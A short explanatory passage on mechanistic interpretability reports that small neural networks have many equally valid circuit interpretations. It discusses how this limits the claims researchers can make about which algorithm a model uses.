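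When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't make the interpretation unique. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

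These networks are tiny compared with language models, and nobody can make such a count for a large model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not extend to larger models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. They also found that preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out.

How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants to claim. The claim "Switching off W makes the model answer prompts where only W ∧ I holds" can be true whichever algorithm the network uses, but to claim "The model first computes W ∧ I and then checks for self-harm", the investigator needs evidence that rules out the alternative algorithms.
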